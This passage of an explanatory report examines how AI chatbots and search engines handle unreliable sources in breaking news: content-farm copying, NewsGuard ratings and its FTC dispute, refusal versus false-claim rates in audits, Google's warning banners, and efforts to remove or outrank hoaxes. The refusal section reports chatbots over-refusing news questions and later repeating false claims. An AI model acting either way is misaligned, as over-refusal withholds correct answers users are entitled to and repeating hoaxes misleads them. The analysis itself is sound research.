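If the three farm pages all come from one invented article, the system should count them as one source. Their combined weight then falls to 0.41 at a score of 0.6, or 1.39 at 0.8. The wire service outweighs them at both scores, so counting copies once keeps the answer correct even when the score is wrong.

Copying can also corrupt the scores. If three of five sources copy one another, they outvote the other two even when they are wrong, because all the weights are equal in the first round. The system then lowers the scores of the other two for disagreeing, while the copiers always match the winning answer and finish with a perfect score. Hwang and colleagues gave each simulated source its own reliability and a chance of having relevant documents, but they didn't simulate copying, so their results don't cover this case.

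Copies are harder to detect than to count, because a farm can have a model reword an article for each site, which defeats a simple comparison of texts. Ownership may be a better clue, since Manach traced most of the French farms to fewer than 300 operators, and registry data linked the 37 sites in NPR's election investigation. A system that scored operators instead of domains would count the owner of 200 sites as one source. Honest newspapers that reprint the same agency report should also count as one source, so a true story in forty newspapers may have only one reporter's work to support it.

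### The scores in ChatGPT and Gemini

NewsGuard (2026) announced on 12 May that its reliability ratings "now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses". The announcement describes an upgrade to NewsGuard's own browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month after a free trial, although the headline reads as though OpenAI and Google had adopted the ratings. According to Mozilla's listing, the Firefox version needs access to the user's data on every website. Subscribers see a score beside each source the chatbot cites. In NewsGuard's example, ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS and the extension shows a score of 15 out of 100.

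The extension doesn't change which pages the chatbot reads or what it writes. Only people who use the extension see scores, and only for links to rated sites, so it can't flag content that an answer repeats without a link.

NewsGuard reported no measured effect on readers. The 28.79% figure in its announcement is how often leading chatbots repeated false claims in NewsGuard's audits, which is the problem the product addresses. The nearest evidence comes from social media. Lin and colleagues mention that quality labels on posts can discourage people from sharing false claims. That effect may not carry over to a tidy paragraph with a small number beside each link, and people who pay for a rating service probably check their sources more than most.

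NewsGuard also runs its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which uses the ratings as a filter. According to NewsGuard, it draws on 12,000 publishers that its analysts consider reliable. NewsGuard promises that Russian and Chinese hoaxes won't get into the answers. The filter should keep out the Pravda network and any site registered that day, but the promise goes too far because reputable sites can carry propaganda narratives too, as the SWARM search results showed.

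### Accusations of bias

The oldest complaint about NewsGuard is that it is politically biased. InfluenceWatch reports that right-of-centre critics accuse it of favouring traditional newspapers and marking down conservative outlets. NewsGuard denies this, saying that its criteria are apolitical and that there is no liberal or conservative way to run a transparent corrections process.

That is a good answer for corrections, but they are worth only 12.5 points. The two largest criteria, worth 40 points together, require analysts to judge what is "egregiously misleading" or unfairly presented, and those judgements can be politically slanted.

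The comparison by Lin and colleagues partly supports NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard's score for Fox News, 57, is within the other three raters' range of 48 to 61. Its score for the New York Times, 100, matches the fact-checkers' score and is higher than the other two. So NewsGuard isn't an outlier on these sites, but, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, averaging raters can't remove a bias that they all share.

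Yang and Menczer mention that left-leaning sites in their data have higher expert ratings. Experts may favour the left, or the right-leaning sites in the sample may have lower standards, and the ratings alone don't show which. The paper also describes an experiment by Pennycook and Rand in which ordinary people's ratings of news sites varied with their politics, but the combined ratings of both sides correlated strongly with those of experts. This makes a large shared bias among the experts less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

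### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

The political complaint became a legal dispute because advertisers use the ratings to decide where their ads run. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. In May 2025 the FTC, under Ferguson, demanded NewsGuard's records going back to 2018, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The FTC later approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, with a condition that NewsGuard argues effectively bars Omnicom from using the ratings.

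NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC is using its powers to punish a private news organisation and impose the chairman's view of "speech nirvana" (NewsGuard, 2026). Ferguson replies in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the agency was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had unlawfully agreed to use such lists to withhold ads. NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients of these demands, many of which don't rate news sites, and it hadn't claimed to have changed anything it published as a result. The investigation's wide reach reasonably supports the FTC's position, while Ferguson's public accusations before it began support NewsGuard's.

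In April the FTC dropped its demand for information from NewsGuard, after settling with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports that, unless a client asks for it, the three groups may not steer ads according to a publisher's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics established or set by a third party". A judge refused to temporarily block the FTC's conditions because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. The appeal court heard the case on 6 October 2026, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm it had suffered.

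The courts are deciding whether the government retaliated, not whether the scores are fair. The settlements apply to advertising agencies rather than AI companies, so developers of AI assistants can still license the ratings. A cautious developer might hesitate to use a product that the FTC's chairman has called a tool of censorship. The settlements could also lead to more ads on content farms, because agencies will need a client's request before applying ratings like NewsGuard's.

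### Small and new outlets

NewsGuard makes some allowance for new publishers. A site less than a year old can pass the corrections test without having corrected anything if analysts find no clear falsehoods. Some other rules can lower the scores of honest outlets. A professional newsroom that withholds its reporters' names because they face reprisals scores 95 instead of 100, which NewsGuard calls a weakness of its system. NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after hearing from its analysts, so a low score can rise.

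Having no score is a bigger handicap. NewsGuard says it covers more than 35,000 sources that account for over 95% of engagement. That may be enough for national news, but in a town of a few hundred people, the outlet with the first accurate report may be unrated. NewsGuard AI would leave it out, as would any assistant that accepted only rated sites. Schuster and colleagues found that models already favor newspapers with larger circulations, so a score based on reputation could add to small papers' disadvantage.

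Estimated scores could help here, since an algorithm can check a little-known newspaper's old stories for far less money than an analyst can. But the newspaper needs an archive, and other outlets must have covered some of the same events. Hwang and colleagues say this makes their method hard to apply to specialised topics, and purely local news has the same problem.

An assistant could also treat an unrated site as unknown instead of giving it a middling score. It could repeat a claim from such a site only if it named the site and noted that no other outlet had confirmed the claim. If the local paper that challenged the Antifa rumour after the Sutherland Springs shooting had been unrated, a default score of 0.5 would have given its article no weight in a vote, and a default of 0.8 would have given it no more weight than any new site that repeated the rumour.

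## Refusals, warnings and spam rules

An assistant that can't tell whether a site is reliable can decline the question or answer it with a warning. Search companies can remove mass-produced pages before an assistant finds them, and reporters can publish better coverage. Companies and researchers have tried all of these, but mostly on ordinary search results or known hoaxes, and rarely in the first hours of an event.

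### Fewer refusals, more false answers

Chatbots now decline far fewer questions than in 2024, when developers had trained most of them to decline most questions about news and politics, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard recorded the change in its regular audits. For each one, analysts chose ten false claims circulating that month and tested each with a neutral, a leading and a malign prompt, as in the Pravda audit.

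NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares two of these rounds. Between August 2024 and August 2025, refusals fell from 31% of responses to none, while responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard describes this as a structural trade-off in which the chatbots gained web search and stopped refusing to answer, but began to treat unreliable pages as credible.

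Correct answers also rose as refusals fell, so the increase in false answers alone doesn't show that chatbots should go back to refusing. NewsGuard (2025) reports in a press release that its broader failure rate, which counts refusals as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. Correct debunks therefore rose from 51% to 65%. Refusals fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 and debunks by 14.

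If a false answer does as much harm as a debunk does good, the old refusals were slightly better on balance, because they prevented 17 false answers and 14 debunks. But those prompts were about hoaxes, and a third of them asked for disinformation. On the BBC news questions that Suzgun and colleagues used, a good assistant was right about 90% of the time. If it had refused 31 of every 100 such questions at random, it would have withheld about 28 right answers to prevent three wrong ones.

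The audit also can't separate the effect of refusing less from the effect of searching more, because both changed in the same year. Perplexity is the closest to a control, since it has searched the web from the start. In August 2024 it debunked every claim, according to The Decoder, so it refused nothing. A year later it repeated false claims in 47% of its responses, and neither new access to search nor fewer refusals can explain that increase. But each chatbot answered only 30 prompts per round, and the results may depend heavily on which ten claims the analysts picked.

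The figures for other rounds are percentages of responses. Those for June 2025 come from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025), and those for July from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| Round | Repeated the false claim | Refused | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30 | 29 | 41 |
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 |
| June 2025 | 28.5 | 11.5 | 60 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
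| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 |

The rate of false claims nearly doubled from August 2024 to August 2025, but it fell from 30% to 20% between the two Julys. In both years the rate moved by 12 to 15 points within a month, when the chatbots themselves can't have changed much. The fall in refusals is much steadier and almost certainly real, but the rise in false claims may mostly reflect an easy month in 2024 and a hard one in 2025.

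In 2026 the audits became quarterly. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in January, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, within the range of earlier rounds. The headline result doesn't include a refusal rate, and NewsGuard announced the May round without one. A separate audit in April tested only Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, on ten state-sponsored claims about the Iran war. Le Chat repeated them in 50% of its English answers and 56.6% of its French ones, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*.

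### Refusing the right questions

A chatbot doesn't have to refuse all news questions to avoid repeating false claims. For *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), NewsGuard asked three voice assistants to produce false claims as radio-style audio. ChatGPT Voice complied 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. NewsGuard attributes Alexa+'s result to its access to accurate news sources. That may be right, but a bot that refused every request would have scored the same, so a test of refusals also needs true claims that the bot ought to accept.

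When an event is only hours old, it is more useful for an assistant to say what is not yet known than to refuse to answer. If police have not named a suspect, saying so is a complete and accurate answer to the question of who the gunman was. A flat refusal leaves the user to look elsewhere, perhaps on the social media feed where the rumour started.

Audits give developers little reason to make assistants wait for confirmation. NewsGuard describes a chatbot that keeps avoiding news prompts as "an incomplete product". That criticism is fair when fact-checkers have already examined the claim, as they have for every claim NewsGuard tests. For the first two hours after a shooting, a fair test would reward an assistant for withholding a name until someone confirmed it, and penalise it for withholding the name afterwards. None of the audits covered so far was scored this way.

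NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says analysts test claims in the month they are spreading, because chatbots start citing debunks as they appear. This makes the audits closer to a live test than most. But a claim can still be weeks old when analysts test it, and NewsGuard includes only claims it can already show to be false.

### Google's warning banners

A system can answer a query and still warn the reader to be careful. Google has placed three kinds of banner above its ordinary search results. One is for queries with no good matches, and another is for results that may not include reliable information. The third, for breaking news, warns that results are changing quickly. Slashdot's *Google Starts Warning Users If Search Results Are Likely To Be Poor* covered this third banner in 2021, when it was new.

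*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) measures how often these banners appear. The researchers collected 1.4 million queries from social media posts that linked to a search, a common way of steering people towards a set of results. They ran each query on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% produced a banner, and roughly 98% of those banners warned only that no results matched the query well.

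The banner about unreliable results appeared for 301 queries in the first wave, or about one in 4,700. It was rarer in the second wave and never appeared in the third. It seems to have disappeared in August 2024, a few months before the US presidential election. Google's results for the affected queries were about as poor as before, so Robertson and colleagues suspect that Google had dropped the banner.

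While the banner was in use, it appeared inconsistently. By the second wave, 154 of the 301 queries had lost it and 74 others had gained one. In June 2024 the researchers ran the 301 queries again, 73 times at intervals of about four hours. Forty queries always produced the banner, 166 never did, and 90 sometimes did. For 25 of those 90, the banner appeared whenever, and only when, one particular page was among the results. For the rest, no single page accounted for it.

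The banner was also easy to avoid. Google lets a searcher restrict results to one site, and the banner never appeared on these searches. One shared query, about detoxing from Covid vaccines, was restricted to naturalnews.com, which has a quality score of zero. A person who follows a link to such a search may not realise that someone else has limited the results to one site.

The number of bad results pages Google missed depends on how "bad" is defined. Google put a banner on fewer than one in 200 pages whose sites had an average quality score of 0.5 or less out of 1. But in the first wave, only 17.9% of the pages with a banner scored that low, so Google was evidently using other criteria. Robertson and colleagues therefore also trained a model on Google's banners. With a strict threshold, it picked out 58 times as many pages as Google in the first wave and 29 times as many in the second.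 They think Google had set its system to avoid unnecessary warnings, even if that meant missing necessary ones.

The breaking-news banner appeared for two queries in each of the first two waves and for ten in the third. These counts are almost useless for judging how the banner is used in an emergency, because people had posted the queries between 2006 and 2023, and most of the events behind them were long over when the researchers searched. A fair test would have to run queries within hours of an event, and Robertson and colleagues suggest collecting shared queries in real time to do this.

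### Whether warnings change what people believe

Robertson and colleagues review moderately encouraging research on labels and warnings. Martel and Rand (2023) found that labels on social media posts can reduce both belief in false claims and their spread. In two experiments with search results, Ludolph and colleagues (2016) and Epstein and colleagues (2017) found that warnings generally helped people judge poor or biased results.

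Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2024) found that warning people that a source's reputation is unknown may slightly lower their trust in accurate sources. If so, these warnings would further disadvantage small newspapers that no one has rated.

These experiments tested labels on posts or lists of links, where a reader who sees a warning can choose another result. A general notice above an AI answer may do less, because the reader can't tell from it which sentence to doubt.

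The audits of AI answers haven't reported anything like Google's banner about fast-changing results. According to Huo, Microsoft says it tells users they are dealing with AI and encourages them to check the sources, but a reminder on every answer can't single out the risky ones. Otherwise, readers depend on the model's own caveats, which are sometimes good. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. But nearly three-quarters of the answers that cited or used a page planted by Guerra and colleagues contained no sign of doubt.

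Unlike a caveat, a banner can be added by software without relying on the model's judgement. The search system already has the facts needed, such as how many results are less than a day old and whether any come from an established outlet. If the only pages that name a gunman are hours old and from unknown sites, the system could tell users so in a fixed notice, even if the model treated those pages as reliable. This is only a proposal, and Google's record shows how easily such notices can become rare and erratic.

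The European Union's AI Act has required labelling of AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), which asks whether the rules will work. They probably won't do much about content farms, because farms by definition hide their use of AI, and an operator of 200 disposable sites is hard to fine. Falsehoods written by people would also go unlabelled.

### Removing pages from search

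Removing a farm's pages from a search index should protect every assistant that uses the index, without the assistant having to warn or refuse. Google's spam policies cover most of the tactics farms use. In March 2024 Google widened its ban on pages made in bulk to manipulate rankings to apply whether people or software wrote them. It also banned buying expired domains to exploit their history, as the group behind the 200 sites DoubleVerify identified did, and placing third-party pages on a respectable site to borrow its ranking.

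Google said the following month that its changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, but it didn't publish the data behind that figure. Robertson and colleagues ran queries over the same period, during which Google completed three core updates and two spam updates. The average quality score of the sites in the results rose only from 0.782 to 0.792.

Both figures could be right, because most content farms have never had a quality score. Google could have removed thousands of them, or very few, without changing that average. DoubleVerify has since recorded growth in AI "slop" sites. There might have been even more without the rules, but the rules clearly haven't made the business unprofitable.

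Evidence on whether removed farms return under new names is indirect. Operators who run dozens of sites lose little when Google removes one, because a replacement costs almost nothing. When some chatbots stopped citing the Pravda network, other Russian outlets took its place in their answers. To settle the question, a researcher would have to trace the owners of removed sites through registry and advertising records, as VisionHeight did when it linked the 37 election sites.

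Removing a site also affects only the index it is removed from. ChatGPT was still citing the Kalamazoo Beacon in late October, when Google's results no longer included it. An assistant with its own crawler needs to enforce its own spam rules or use a search partner that does.

Removing individual answers is an even narrower fix. In response to NPR, Microsoft withdrew Bing's summaries for the failed questions, which fixes the reported queries and perhaps nothing else. According to Huo, Google had also updated some of its answers, and DuckDuckGo asks users to flag bad answers and fixes them "continuously". A user has to notice the error first, which may take hours on the night of an event.

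Withholding the summary does have some support as a general rule, though. A search engine that does so still gives the user a page of ordinary links, unlike a chatbot that declines to answer. In NPR's test, AI summaries did worse than the first page of links, so dropping the summary whenever sources were thin might have served those users better, provided the search engine could detect thin sources.

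### Filling the void

Golebiewski and boyd argued that the lasting remedy for a data void is good material. *Data Void Exploits* (Mannino, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a short version of their 2024 paper, studies how to publish that material most effectively. It models the void as a game between a disinformer and a "mitigator", who publishes accurate pages in reply. At each turn, each side adds one page, and a search algorithm ranks everything published so far.

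Each side's score in the game is the sum of 1/rank for its pages, so higher positions count for much more. If a hoax holds the first and fourth places in the results and corrections hold the second and third, the hoax scores 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 and the corrections score 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83. A single correction in first place would score 1, more than those two corrections combined.

Mannino and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which page to add next:

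- Random: the mitigator picks any available page.
- Greedy: the mitigator starts with the pages that match the search best and have the most influence, such as links from other sites.
- Multiobjective greedy: the mitigator does the same but marks down pages that would be expensive to place.

An aggressive strategy beat random choice 95% of the time, and the choice mattered most in the early turns. In practice, this means asking a well-linked newspaper or agency to publish the correction first and adding smaller sites later. Mannino and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers form consortia and link to one another's pages. The experiment on planted pages also supports starting with established sites, since pages on an established domain appeared far more often than pages on new sites.

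The 95% means that the greedy mitigator did better than a random one, which is a weak test because a mitigator can pass it without ever outranking the disinformer. The simulation used Wikipedia pages in place of the web, let both sides publish at the same pace, and assumed that the mitigator already knew which search terms to defend. It measured search rankings and didn't involve an AI assistant.

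They also traced a real case, using Google's date filter to approximate what people would have seen on past dates. Nellie Ohr, whose husband was involved in the investigation of Donald Trump's alleged links to Russia, began to appear in a conspiracy theory in mid-2017. Followers of QAnon, a far-right movement, posted about her on Reddit and Twitter before any authoritative source did, and prominent conservative sites took up the story in 2018. Corrections later rose in the rankings, and the two sides alternated for about two years before the results settled. The corrections did best when major newspapers were debunking the theory and searches were at their peak.

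In a trial by Full Fact (2026), several chatbots gave better answers soon after a fact check appeared. Supplying the evidence directly can also help. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. NewsGuard says its testing has cut failures by two-thirds or more, but it has a commercial interest in that figure because it licenses its database of debunked claims to developers.

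Each of these methods works only if somebody already knows the truth. In the hours before police identify a gunman, nobody can publish the right name. A newsroom can publish a page that addresses the question people are searching for, with a headline such as "Who was the gunman? Police have not named anyone", and update it through the night. An assistant that searched for the name would find at least one relevant page to set against the hoax. This would take little work, but Mannino and colleagues did not test pages of this kind, and a defence such as RobustRAG would probably discard them.

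### What the companies say they do

The companies' replies to NPR, as Huo reports them, are mostly about accuracy in general. The table lists them next to what outside tests can show about an event that happened only hours earlier.

| Company | What it says it does | Evidence for the first hours of an event |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tells its models to rely on reliable sources and favour positions with the strongest scientific support | Untested |
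| Anthropic | Designs Claude to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict | Tested on false premises and propaganda, with mixed results, but not in the first hours |
| Meta | Filters training data and trains its models for safety | Untested; training filters can't cover an event that happens later |
| Microsoft | Bases answers on search results and encourages users to check sources | Untested; offers little protection when the search results are bad |
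| Google | Gives users context and links so that they can learn more | Untested |

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, has a rule that they should use reliable sources. This rule suits a question about vaccines better than one about a gunman's identity, because there is no scientific position on who fired the shots. It also doesn't cover what a model should do when there are no reliable sources yet.

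In May 2024, after AI Overviews had given some widely mocked answers, the head of Google Search, Liz Reid, wrote that the company aimed not to show them on hard news topics, where freshness and factuality matter. By July 2026 that aim had evidently weakened or narrowed, since AI Overviews appeared for all but three of NPR's 30 questions about recent wars and politics. They debunked most of the false stories, so the change may have done some good, but users can no longer assume Google will withhold AI Overviews on hard news.

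OpenAI used a stricter measure for the 2024 US election. Starting on election day, ChatGPT told people who asked for results to check outlets such as the Associated Press and Reuters. OpenAI counted about two million such responses over two days but didn't report how many people followed the advice. Elections suit this measure well because everyone knows in advance when they will happen and which organisations will report the count. For a shooting, OpenAI would first need to detect the event and then find a source that already had the answer.
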